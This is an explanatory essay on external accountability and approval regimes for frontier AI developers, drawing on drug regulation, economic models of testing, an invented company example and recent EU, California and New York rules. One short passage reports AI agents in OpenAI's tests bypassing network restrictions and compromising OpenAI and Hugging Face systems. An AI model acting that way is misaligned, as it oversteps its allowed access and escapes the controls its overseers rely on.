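# Approval structures and external accountability for AI development projects

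## What accountability requires and what an approval structure is

Approval structures and external accountability both give people who do not work for an AI developer some power over it. A developer is the organisation that trains an AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, as opposed to a firm that builds products on the finished model. It is externally accountable when someone outside it can demand an explanation of its conduct, judge the answer and impose consequences. An approval structure is any arrangement under which a project may not take a given step until an outside body agrees. Governments have long required such approval for vaccines, nuclear reactors and sensitive exports, and proposals to extend it to software are older than the current generation of AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites Andrew Tutt's 2017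 call for an "FDA for algorithms", after the US Food and Drug Administration, and the licensing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee in 2023.

The steps in question are training, evaluation, internal deployment and release. In a training run, the developer's computers use large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The developer also runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model in its own work, for instance to write code or to help train the next model. In a release, the developer gives outsiders access to the model, either by running a service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Internal deployment can begin well before release, and some models are never released.

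Most of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Guha and colleagues quote a different definition from a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and others, which covers highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Last year's frontier model no longer meets the first definition, but it is as dangerous as before and so can still meet the second.

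### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to give a count of what they owned. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens observed that the direction has since reversed, and citizens now call the authorities to account. He thought the term had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrow definition that one can check against the facts.

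Under this definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum may be a regulator, a court, a board, a parliament or sometimes a journalist. It can question the actor and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Publishing documents, which Bovens calls transparency, is not enough for accountability because no particular body has to read them or ask about them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, still starts from Bovens's definition.

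Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens holds that it should, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from just supplying information. But Bovens found the word "sanction" too legal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but still obtain redress, and an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to act. The consequence can therefore come from a different body than the one that examined the conduct. This matters for AI because the people who can test a frontier model are rarely the people who can restrain its developer.

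*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Bovens's list of elements includes neither standards nor the question of who is entitled to judge, which occupies much of Grant and Keohane's article. One answer is those who delegated power to the actor being judged, as voters do to a government, and another is those affected by that power.

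Neither answer fits an AI company well. Nobody delegated to it the power to train a frontier model, and Grant and Keohane point out that multinational firms in general acquired their power without delegation. Giving a say to everyone affected would include too many people, since anyone who buys petrol could then claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. In practice, that leaves the law of the states where a company operates and the looser pressure of reputation. Activists applied that pressure to Nike in the 1990s over sweatshop labour, although the company had not necessarily broken any law.

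In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) apply the concept to AI through seven questions: in what field, about what conduct, who answers, to whom, by what standard, through what procedure, and with what result. In their example, a bank that uses an AI system to grant loans answers to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm because the data were discriminatory. The customer asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised. They also distinguish four goals that policymakers combine in different ways: compliance with norms, reporting, oversight and enforcement. The scheme is most useful as a checklist. Its weakness is the assumption that a forum's authority comes from delegated tasks, which fits the bank better than a company that set itself the task.

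### Four stages and an invented release

Together, these definitions describe four stages of accountability. First, someone must assign the duty to account, settling who must explain what to which forum. Second, the developer must inform the forum and answer its questions. Third, the forum judges the developer's conduct against a standard. Fourth, consequences follow. Suppose a company called Halden has trained a new model and plans to release it in March, in a country with a national AI safety office.

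Legislators there have required developers of frontier models to report to the office on biological risks before release, so Halden knows what it must account for and to whom. Without that rule, Halden and the start-up that retrained its model for chemistry students could each blame the other when something goes wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, concludes that both developers and the firms that deploy their models should be accountable. Developers make the upstream decisions and know things about the model that others don't, while the deploying firms control the setting in which it does good or harm.

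Legislators also have to choose which act triggers the duty. Halden's engineers have used the model since October, and a duty tied to release does not cover that use. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has complained that testing currently takes place mainly in the run-up to public release, although risk arises earlier, in development and internal use. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) repeats this complaint.

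In January Halden sends the office its test results, which show that the model gave usable advice in 3 of 200 attempts when asked to help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. An official asks what happens when testers first remove the training that makes the model refuse, as someone who stole the model might. Halden runs the test again that way and gets 61. The first figure was accurate, but an office with no right to ask questions would have learned nothing more, and one with no right to information would have had only the launch announcement.

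The office had published a limit in advance, 20 in 200 with the refusals removed, so 61 is a failure. Without a published limit, both sides could accept the figure and still disagree about what it meant. Halden would say that a library offers the same help. That argument has a real counterpart in a 2023 exercise at MIT, where students without a scientific background got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. A test result alone settles little until someone decides how much help, beyond what existing sources give, is too much.

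The office can now order Halden to hold the model back, repair it or pay a fine. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that accountability concerns the future as well as the past, and so adds a step after the sanction in which the AI system itself is changed. Here, an order to repair and retest the model would be that step. Without the power to impose consequences, the office would write a critical letter and Halden would still release the model in March.

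A penalty that officials do not enforce may do little better. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results, and those who delay can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 per cent of sampled trials were in breach, while officials had avoided punitive action. The figure does not prove that lax enforcement caused the breaches, but the sponsors probably did not fear the fines.

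### Answerability and internal review

Without the last stage, Halden would still have to explain itself. Novelli and colleagues use "answerability" for the whole relation between actor and forum, whereas Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, reserve it for the duty to explain and justify, with no consequence attached. The narrower sense is more useful because so many arrangements for AI require only explanation and justification. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to record who took each important decision, but they concede that such a record provides only answerability, and that naming the decision-maker is merely decorative if the record can change nothing.

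Experience with outside advisers supports the same conclusion. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes the senior boards of external observers that were a feature of AI ethics before ChatGPT. The boards could not bring about internal change, so those involved took their worries to the public, which alienated the insiders further. This is a summary judgement, not based on a count of boards, but the mechanism is plausible enough, since advisers whom nobody has to obey can apply pressure only through publicity.

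Some laws penalise the breach of one duty but not another. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that do not, but *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that the state created no new liability for the harm itself. A developer that causes an incident must therefore report it, but any liability for the harm depends on older law.

Developers also review their own models, and these reviews can constrain what they do. Grant and Keohane include hierarchical accountability, in which superiors can dismiss subordinates or narrow their tasks, among the mechanisms that operate in practice. A chief executive can make a safety team's objection decisive but can also overrule it, in which case the company has accounted for its conduct only to itself. Novelli and colleagues hold that an actor accountable only to itself is not accountable, since accountability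 involves scrutiny from an external point of view.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a laboratory can say no and, separately, what outsiders can do when they disagree. They judge that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This includes the third-party evaluators to whom Anthropic promised permanent, employee-level access in September 2026, a commitment OpenAI also made. Whether these evaluators are independent enough is a separate question.

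Insiders know their systems better than outsiders do, but the advantage is smaller than it looks. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in the company's own tests. Only an audit in July revealed its wider significance. The agents had bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

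### The range of outside powers

Six powers, roughly from the weakest to the strongest, cover most of what governments and scholars have proposed.

| Power | What the developer must do | What the outside body can do | Approval structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish stated facts about a model | Read them, as anyone can | No |
| Registration | File details with a public authority and keep them current | Keep a list, follow up, penalise failure to register | No |
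| Notice with a waiting period | Announce a step and hold it for a fixed time | Ask questions, prepare, object | Only if an objection binds |
| Audit | Open its records and systems to an examiner | Check the developer's statements and report | Only if the next step depends on a pass |
| Licence of the developer | Obtain and keep permission to carry on an activity | Refuse, attach conditions, suspend, revoke | Yes, for entry into the activity |
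| Approval of each step | Submit evidence for one training run, internal use or release | Refuse that step | Yes, every time |

An approval structure makes the developer wait for permission. US law has a requirement that resembles this, under which agents of foreign principals must register with the Justice Department before they begin certain activities, but they only have to file the papers. Guha and colleagues describe registration as a check-the-box activity that lets a government monitor a field and respond to problems, and licensing as a system in which officials review and deliberate before they grant permission. A rule's name is not a reliable guide to how it works in practice. American pesticide "registration" works as a licence because officials weigh costs and benefits in detail before granting it, and a disclosure rule can shut out most developers if complying is expensive enough.

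Merger control is an example of notice with a waiting period. Companies planning a large merger in the United States notify the antitrust agencies and then wait, normally for thirty days. The wait gives the agency time to review the deal, but the decision stays with the companies unless the agency goes to court and a judge intervenes. If the agency could block the deal simply by objecting, the same procedure would be an approval structure in which not objecting counts as approval. An audit ranks higher than notice because the examiner sees the evidence and not just a description of it, though an audit done after release is too late to prevent the release.

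Proposals often blur the difference between licensing a developer and approving a model. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023, would have licensed the companies that run dominant platforms and required their executives to certify compliance every year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring permission to deploy a particular high-risk model widely, which amounts to approving a step in a project. They also considered requiring permission to develop such a model, since someone may steal it before release or the developer may never intend to release it.

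*AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes licensing, which determines who may engage in an activity, from mandatory standards, which set rules for how it is done. A regulator who can revoke a licence has power over everything the company does, but revocation is a clumsy tool because it may close a business over a single bad model. Requiring approval for each step lets the regulator act on one model at a time, but it creates much more work. Developers update their models often, and Guha and colleagues point out that regulators would have to say when an update is substantial enough to need a new application. Scholars use the term "approval regulation" when the regulator requires the tests and decides on their results, as with new medicines.

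### Approval before the act, accountability after it

Grant and Keohane would class a requirement that another party agree first as part of checks and balances, not as accountability. For them, accountability always works after the fact, by exposing, judging and sanctioning what someone did. By their definition, impeachment is an accountability mechanism but the US president's veto is a check. Bovens too treats accountability as retrospective, but lists a forum's veto among its possible consequences. Bovens also describes ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they travel to Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is unconvinced.

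The less tidy view seems better for AI. When Halden applies for permission to release, it explains the training and testing it has already done, and it can be refused as a consequence. Approval can also exist without accountability. An official who could veto a release without asking Halden for an explanation would control the company but not hold it to account.

The practical difference is what the forum can still prevent. Fines and lawsuits after a release can deter people who anticipate them, as Grant and Keohane acknowledge. The forum then judges what happened rather than what might happen, but it cannot undo the release or its effects. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that irreversible decisions can be controlled only before the point of no return. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, since nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers.

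Approval happens at that earlier moment, so the official must decide on a forecast. In Halden's case, the official has the figure of 61 in 200, and no one has yet been harmed. Some risks will not show up in any test before deployment, as NTIA notes. An approved developer must therefore still answer to a forum afterwards for what the tests missed and for any result it falsified to get approval.

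## How a power to refuse changes what developers do

A regulator that can refuse a product influences the company long before it applies for approval, because the company plans its tests around the decision it expects. Most of what researchers know about this comes from regulating medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) draws on that experience to define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of its next step.

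The power to restrict entry and a requirement to produce evidence can exist separately. Many governments make a business pay a fee or file a form before it opens, which restricts entry but produces no evidence about what the business sells. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did the reverse. It required developers of the largest models to report certain test results but let them go ahead whatever the results were. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other when one regulator holds both. The regulator needs reliable results to decide, so it checks how firms run their tests, and firms follow its testing rules because they need its approval.

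### The steps of drug approval

Congress built up the powers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over more than half a century, mostly in response to disasters. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) recounts the main steps. A 1906 law penalised companies that adulterated or mislabelled medicines but let them sell a drug whenever they liked. Then Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people, and in 1938 Congress made companies submit safety data before marketing a drug. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, the 1962 amendments required proof that a drug works and let the agency set standards for every stage of testing.

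Under the present system, a company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application with the animal results, manufacturing details and plans for the human trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, officials have 30 days to review the application. They can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare, and officials more often send comments. This first veto applies to testing because a trial can injure people before the drug is on sale.

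Human trials then run in three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mainly to find out what dose the body tolerates. About 70 per cent of drugs go on to the next phase.
- Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It adds safety data and helps researchers design the larger trials, and about 33 per cent of drugs go on.
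- Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. It is meant to show whether the drug helps them, and it can reveal side effects too rare or slow to appear earlier. Between 25 and 30 per cent go on.

Multiplied together, these rates imply that six or seven of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 get past phase 3. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) reports that companies submitted to the FDA 2,789, or 16.7 per cent, of the 16,723 drugs they had tested on people over some thirty years. By either measure, most drugs drop out before the agency has to refuse them. Many would have done so without a regulator, because they did not work or would not have made money.

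A company that continues submits a New Drug Application. The FDA says this dossier must contain everything about the drug, from animal data to the last trial, including studies from abroad and the proposed label. The agency can refuse to file an incomplete dossier, but under FDA guidance it has 60 days to tell the applicant why, and the applicant may dispute the decision. Once the agency accepts a dossier, a team that includes physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists has six to ten months to decide. The shorter period is for drugs expected to significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that review times largely matched the FDA's goals.

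Approval does not end the company's duties. The FDA may order further trials, often called phase 4, on several thousand patients. It also inspects factories, collects reports of harm, and can require a new warning on the label or remove the drug from sale.

### Why firms test more, and when they give up

Economists and political scientists have modeled this process mathematically, starting from a difference in standards between the company and the agency. A company that expects a profit may want to sell a marginally effective drug that an agency responsible for patients' safety would reject. The agency therefore demands more evidence than the company would gather on its own.

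In Carpenter and Ting's model, nobody knows a product's true quality, but the firm has a better estimate than the regulator. The firm can run up to two experiments, each of which visibly succeeds or fails. At each point it can apply for approval, test again if it has an experiment left, or withdraw. If the regulator approves a product of quality x, the firm receives x, less what it has spent on experiments and on the application. The regulator receives x − k, where k measures how much more the regulator demands than the firm does. By assumption, a product with a good initial estimate deserves approval after one success, and a product with a poor initial estimate needs two.

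Firms with good estimates and good early results tend to apply first, while the others withdraw or test again in the hope of improving their record. The threat of refusal therefore partly sorts products before officials review them, and lets the regulator approve good products from a pool that it would have rejected as a whole. The regulator can deter the worst applications, but it cannot reliably tell a product just below the bar from one just above it, so even a perfectly rational regulator approves some bad products and rejects some good ones.

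Henry and Ottaviani focus on how long the firm keeps testing. In their model, the regulator gains G from approving a good product and loses B from approving a bad one. If the regulator had to decide immediately, it would approve when the probability that the product is good is at least B / (G + B). The firm gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, and pays for research for as long as it continues. It therefore stops when the evidence is strong enough for approval, or so poor that the chance of approval no longer justifies the cost.

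The two stopping points move together. If the regulator demands stronger evidence, approval costs the firm more to reach, so the firm gives up sooner after bad news. A stricter standard therefore produces more evidence about products that test well and less about those that start badly, some of which would have turned out to be good.

The bar also depends on what the regulator can commit to. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which roughly match the stages of American drug law:

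- The firm may apply only once, and gets a yes or no on the evidence it has. It stops testing as soon as that evidence is barely sufficient. This resembles the period before 1938, when doctors decided whether to adopt a drug.
- The regulator can always ask for more evidence, as it could after 1938. It sets the highest bar of the three, and firms give up soonest.
- The regulator fixes its bar before research starts, as after 1962. It chooses a lower bar than in the second arrangement, because a lower bar keeps firms testing.

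The firm and the regulator both do better under the third arrangement than under the second, so there is a case for publishing a pass mark in advance. If tests were free and delay harmless, a regulator that set its pass mark in advance would make no mistakes. But when tests are expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better under the first arrangement, where the regulator's veto is weakest. The regulator in the model asks for too much evidence because it does not pay for the tests or count the firm's gain from approval.

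This result is a warning against strict approval standards and slow tests, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. In the model, whoever approves a product also bears the harm if it is bad, as a patient does with a drug. A business that buys access to an AI model bears little of the harm if someone else uses the same model to make a pathogen. If buyers were the only check, they would accept too much risk, which strengthens the case for a public veto. Both models also assume that everyone sees the true test results.

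A second incentive comes from the products a firm has not yet submitted. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, partly because of patents. Even a profitable company therefore depends on future approvals and has reason to behave well with the agency, since a good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, that most of the mathematical models cover a single product and leave this incentive out. Carpenter's own earlier models include it. An AI developer that expects to release a new model every few months would have the same incentive, but it would be weaker if the developer thought its next model was worth more than all the later ones together.

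### An invented example

Suppose that Halden, the imaginary company from the previous section, has another model ready. All figures here are invented. Halden and the safety office agree that the model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 1 to Halden and 1 to society. Releasing an unsafe one is worth −3 to Halden, because of lawsuits and lost customers, and −30 to society.

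By the formula above, Halden gains on average from a release if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the model is safe, but society gains on average only if that confidence is above 30/31, or about 96.8 per cent. At 90 per cent, Halden is well above its own threshold, and without a veto it could release the model today.

Now suppose safe models pass a test 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones pass it 30 per cent of the time. The odds that the model is safe start at 9 to 1, and society's bar is 30 to 1. Each pass multiplies the odds by 95/30, or about 3.17. One pass raises them to 28.5 to 1, a confidence of 96.6 per cent, which is just below the bar. A second pass raises them to about 90 to 1, or 98.9 per cent, which is well above it.

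Halden might well run the first test without being told to, since it raises the company's expected gain from 0.60 to about 0.77. A second test would add only 0.02, so even a modest fee would deter Halden from running it. For society, though, the second test turns an average loss into a large average gain. Halden runs the second test because the office can refuse the release.

The drawback is that the office refuses about 10 per cent of safe models, because the chance that a safe model passes twice is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. It also approves 9 per cent of unsafe models.

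Next, suppose the test is worse at catching unsafe models, which now pass it 90 per cent of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so it takes 23 passes in a row to raise them from 9:1 to 30:1. A safe model has a 31 per cent chance of passing all 23, so the office refuses 69 per cent of safe models. The table gives the results for 1,000 such models, with the last column calculated from unrounded figures.

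| Arrangement | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, no test | 900 | 100 | 0 | −2,100 |
| No veto, one good test by choice | 855 | 30 | 45 | −45 |
| Veto, two passes of the good test | 812 | 9 | 88 | +542 |
| Veto, 23 passes of the weak test | 277 | 9 | 623 | +11 |

The value of a veto depends on the quality of the tests behind it. In the last two rows, the office applies the same bar and lets through about the same number of unsafe models, but the weak test removes nearly all the benefit. It leaves society hardly better off than if the office had banned every release, which would score zero.

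The example also shows Henry and Ottaviani's point about firms that give up. Halden would pay for the good test even if each round cost 40 per cent of what a safe release earns. With the weak test, it faces about 13 rounds on average, even if it stops at the first failure, and has only a 29 per cent chance of approval, so it would not apply at all if a round cost more than about 2 per cent of those earnings. The office would then never see the model or record a refusal.

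These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that an unsafe model that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. If every round misses the same problems, further passes add little. In the extreme case, Halden's model would stay at 96.6 per cent however many times it passed the good test, and the office could never approve it. A later section covers whether current AI tests are closer to the good test or the weak one.

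How the office words its rule also affects which tests developers want. If the rule requires a set level of confidence that a model is safe, a developer has good reason to invest in better tests, because the good test raises its chance of approval from 29 to 82 per cent. But if the rule requires only two passes of some recognised test, a developer that cared only about approval would choose the weak test, which gives it an 89 per cent chance of approval and leaves the office only about 91 per cent confident that the model is safe.

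### Harmful drugs approved and useful drugs delayed

The FDA has made both kinds of error. The best-known harmful approval that Carpenter and Ting discuss is Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck withdrew worldwide in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, estimated in a controversial memorandum that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003.

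To see how common such errors are, Carpenter and Ting examined 1,071 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1984. Companies or regulators later withdrew 6.1 per cent of them in at least one other highly developed country. In an older sample of 196 drugs, from 1976 to 1985, half needed serious changes to their labels after approval. Neither figure is a true error rate, because a withdrawal abroad suggests but does not prove that the FDA was wrong, and a drug with a new warning may still be worth having.

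Carpenter and Ting also looked at which companies the errors came from. Among large companies whose drugs had spent a long time in development, the more experienced ones had fewer drugs withdrawn, as their model predicted. For quickly developed drugs the model predicted the opposite, but the evidence for that was weaker. Although some of the groups they compared were small, the finding supports their broader point that a regulator's mistakes depend partly on who chooses to apply and when.

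Critics of the FDA have long cited beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, as a useful treatment that came too late. William Wardell, a physician, estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting repeat the figure but caution that Wardell reached it without a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of nobody who had confirmed it. Another account estimated fewer deaths and blamed the FDA less.

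The two death tolls are too uncertain to compare, and they measure different things. Doctors can examine patients harmed by an approved drug, but delay harms people who never received the drug, so somebody has to estimate what would have happened if they had. Outright rejections are even harder to judge. Carpenter and Ting note that the United States eventually approves most drugs that other countries accept, and that nobody can identify the good drugs that every country wrongly rejected. Drugs that firms gave up on early leave even less evidence. A regulator that counts only visible harm will therefore underestimate the harm its caution causes.

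Delay can also come from a shortage of examiners. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency agreed to hire 600 more examiners with the money. Average decision times had been between 21 and 29 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025), and are now about ten. The agency estimated at the time that a company might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on sale. An AI office with too few examiners would cause similar delays, even if its standards were lenient.

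The FDA's record is worse after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of the drugs that the agency approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments (31 per cent) and had submitted 8 studies for the agency's review. The count covers a single year's approvals, and some of the studies may not yet have been due, but it fits with the unreported trial results that Guha and colleagues describe. Companies have less incentive to finish studies once a drug is on sale, because they already have the approval they wanted and the agency can punish them severely only by taking a medicine away from patients who use it.

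*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the American research group AI Now Institute, also concludes that a regulator has most power just before a product enters the market, and much less afterwards. If an AI office lets a developer release a model in return for a promise to finish testing later, it gives up most of its power over the developer before it sees the evidence. Developers should finish any tests that could change the office's decision before the office makes it.

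### Approval as a source of information

AI Now also argues that approval produces knowledge. The institute convened physicians, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials to discuss the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Because a company must prove its case before it can sell, it pays for research that a competitive market would not reward. The FDA then publishes part of what it receives, along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Other researchers, regulators and rival firms can build on those findings.

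The agency does not deserve all the credit for this. Carpenter and Ezell stress that its standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, many of which began elsewhere. The two influences are hard to separate because we cannot observe the twentieth century without the FDA. But the argument does change how to value testing. In the invented example, the office used the test results only to decide on one model. If other developers also learned from the results how models fail, or the office learned which tests to trust, the second round of testing would be worth more than the table shows.

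Drug companies must show that a product is both safe and effective, because the agency weighs benefit against risk. AI Now complains that AI policy has concentrated on harm and rarely asks developers for evidence of benefit. The complaint has some force, since the formula for setting the bar needs a figure for both the gain and the loss. AI Now also warns that benefit and risk are easier to weigh for a particular application than for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. It does not say whether the United States should create an AI agency.

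### The conditions behind the drug model

An AI regulator could copy the FDA's procedures and still fail, because much of what makes them work lies outside the agency. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that support approval in medicine and consider how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | In medicine | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite thing to approve | A molecule, which the law defines | Developers and users can alter a model after approval |
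| Identifiable firms | Patents and high costs make the makers known | The leading developers are known, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Tests that measure the risk | Researchers know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability | Some harms have no known probability, and others nobody has yet imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Much testing happens inside the company, and records vary |
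| Visible development and sale | Insurers, prescribers and drug police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need data centres that outsiders can notice; small or foreign projects are harder to see |
| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of firms, with doctors who set and enforce standards | Few leading firms so far, and young professional standards |

A drug that the FDA approves on thin evidence still has to convince doctors, who may decline to prescribe it, and insurers, who may refuse to pay. AI Now calls them a second line of defence and finds little comparable in AI, where many smaller companies depend on the largest ones for computing power. Bank regulators have a different kind of support, staff and data, which lets them scrutinise banks far more closely than anyone scrutinises AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners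 across American government agencies, and banks send their regulators hundreds of figures every quarter.

Carpenter and Ezell judge that AI fits the drug model worst in enforcing the rules on testing and development and in measuring catastrophic risk. Measurement is the more serious problem in the invented example, where poor measurement turned a useful veto into something close to a ban. They do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it began in 1906 with inspection and removal powers but no veto over most medicines. Stricter American rules also did not lead to a race to the bottom. European countries long asked for less evidence, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider theirs the stricter.

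That history is a reason to start with reporting duties and add a veto as the tests improve. But Carpenter and Ezell see a weakness in this approach. Drug law advanced after disasters that killed or injured thousands but left Congress able to respond. If the worst predictions about AI are right, the first disaster might be hard to recover from.

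## Deciding which steps need approval and who must ask

Drug law specifies what needs approval and who must ask for it. Carpenter and Ezell note that it regulates the molecule even more than the firm, and that the applicant is the "sponsor", the company that prepares the dossier, whether or not it discovered the drug. For AI, legislators still have to choose which act needs permission, what unit the permission covers, and the threshold above which the rule applies.

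The rules for frontier models in the European Union, California and New York require developers to notify officials, file reports and publish documents, but not to wait for approval. Their drafters still faced the same three choices, and an approval structure that reused the rules' definitions would have the same gaps.

### The act and the unit

An office that must approve the start of a large training run can, by refusing, prevent everything that follows, including theft of the finished model. But it would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities, because there is no model to test yet. An office that approves release can see test results, but by then employees may have used the model for months. If approval is required before internal deployment instead, officials can see test results before the company depends on the model.

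Release can also happen in stages. A developer may offer a model to a few vetted organisations, then to any paying customer, and later publish the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators sort models into three tiers of access. Anyone could download small teaching models, users of stronger ones might have to register, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. Under such a scheme, moving a model to a wider tier would need a separate decision.

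Current laws mostly attach their requirements to a model's first release. In the EU the trigger is the "first making available" of a model on the market. In California the trigger is when a developer "deploys" a model, which means letting a third party use it, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that gave ten customers a model in May could open it to millions in June without setting off either trigger again, though in the EU the developer would still have to keep assessing the risks.

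The unit of approval can be a model, a system, a facility or a company. Tests produce evidence about a particular model, so the model is the natural unit for decisions based on tests. A system, meaning a model together with its software and tools, is closer to what causes harm, but a single model may run inside thousands of systems.

A facility is a data centre or a cluster of linked computers. Outsiders can notice a large one but can't tell what it is computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two of them would license or monitor clusters, one above 10¹⁷ operations a second and the other above 10¹⁸. Both would also regulate training runs above 10²⁵ total operations. At full speed, a cluster at the lower limit would take about three years to perform that many operations, and one at the higher limit about four months.

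One of New York's requirements applies to the company as a whole rather than to each model. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the state's RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, not its models. Filing is a condition of operating, as with a licence, but officials do not judge whether the company is fit to operate.

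### Compute, capability and company size

Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten million billion billion) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings duties to test the model and reduce its dangers.

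California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) contain the same two figures. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

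| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Model threshold | 10²³ operations for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company threshold | None | $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties and registration |
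| Main trigger | First supply on the EU market, with notice sometimes due before training | Access for a third party | Access for a third party, plus registration before development in the state |
| Internal use | Counts if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU | Large developers must assess the risks, with special attention to "extensive" use | Same as California |
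| Modification | Another firm takes on duties above one-third of the original compute | Developer sets its own test of "substantially modified" | Same as California |

Developers can estimate compute before they train anything. The European Commission therefore expects them to make this estimate before the main training run, and to notify it within two weeks if the planned total exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An office that wanted to approve training runs in advance would need a measure like compute, because test results and sales don't exist yet.

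But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models well behind the frontier. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so dangerous models can appear below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude the models that are well behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the dangerous models that use less compute.

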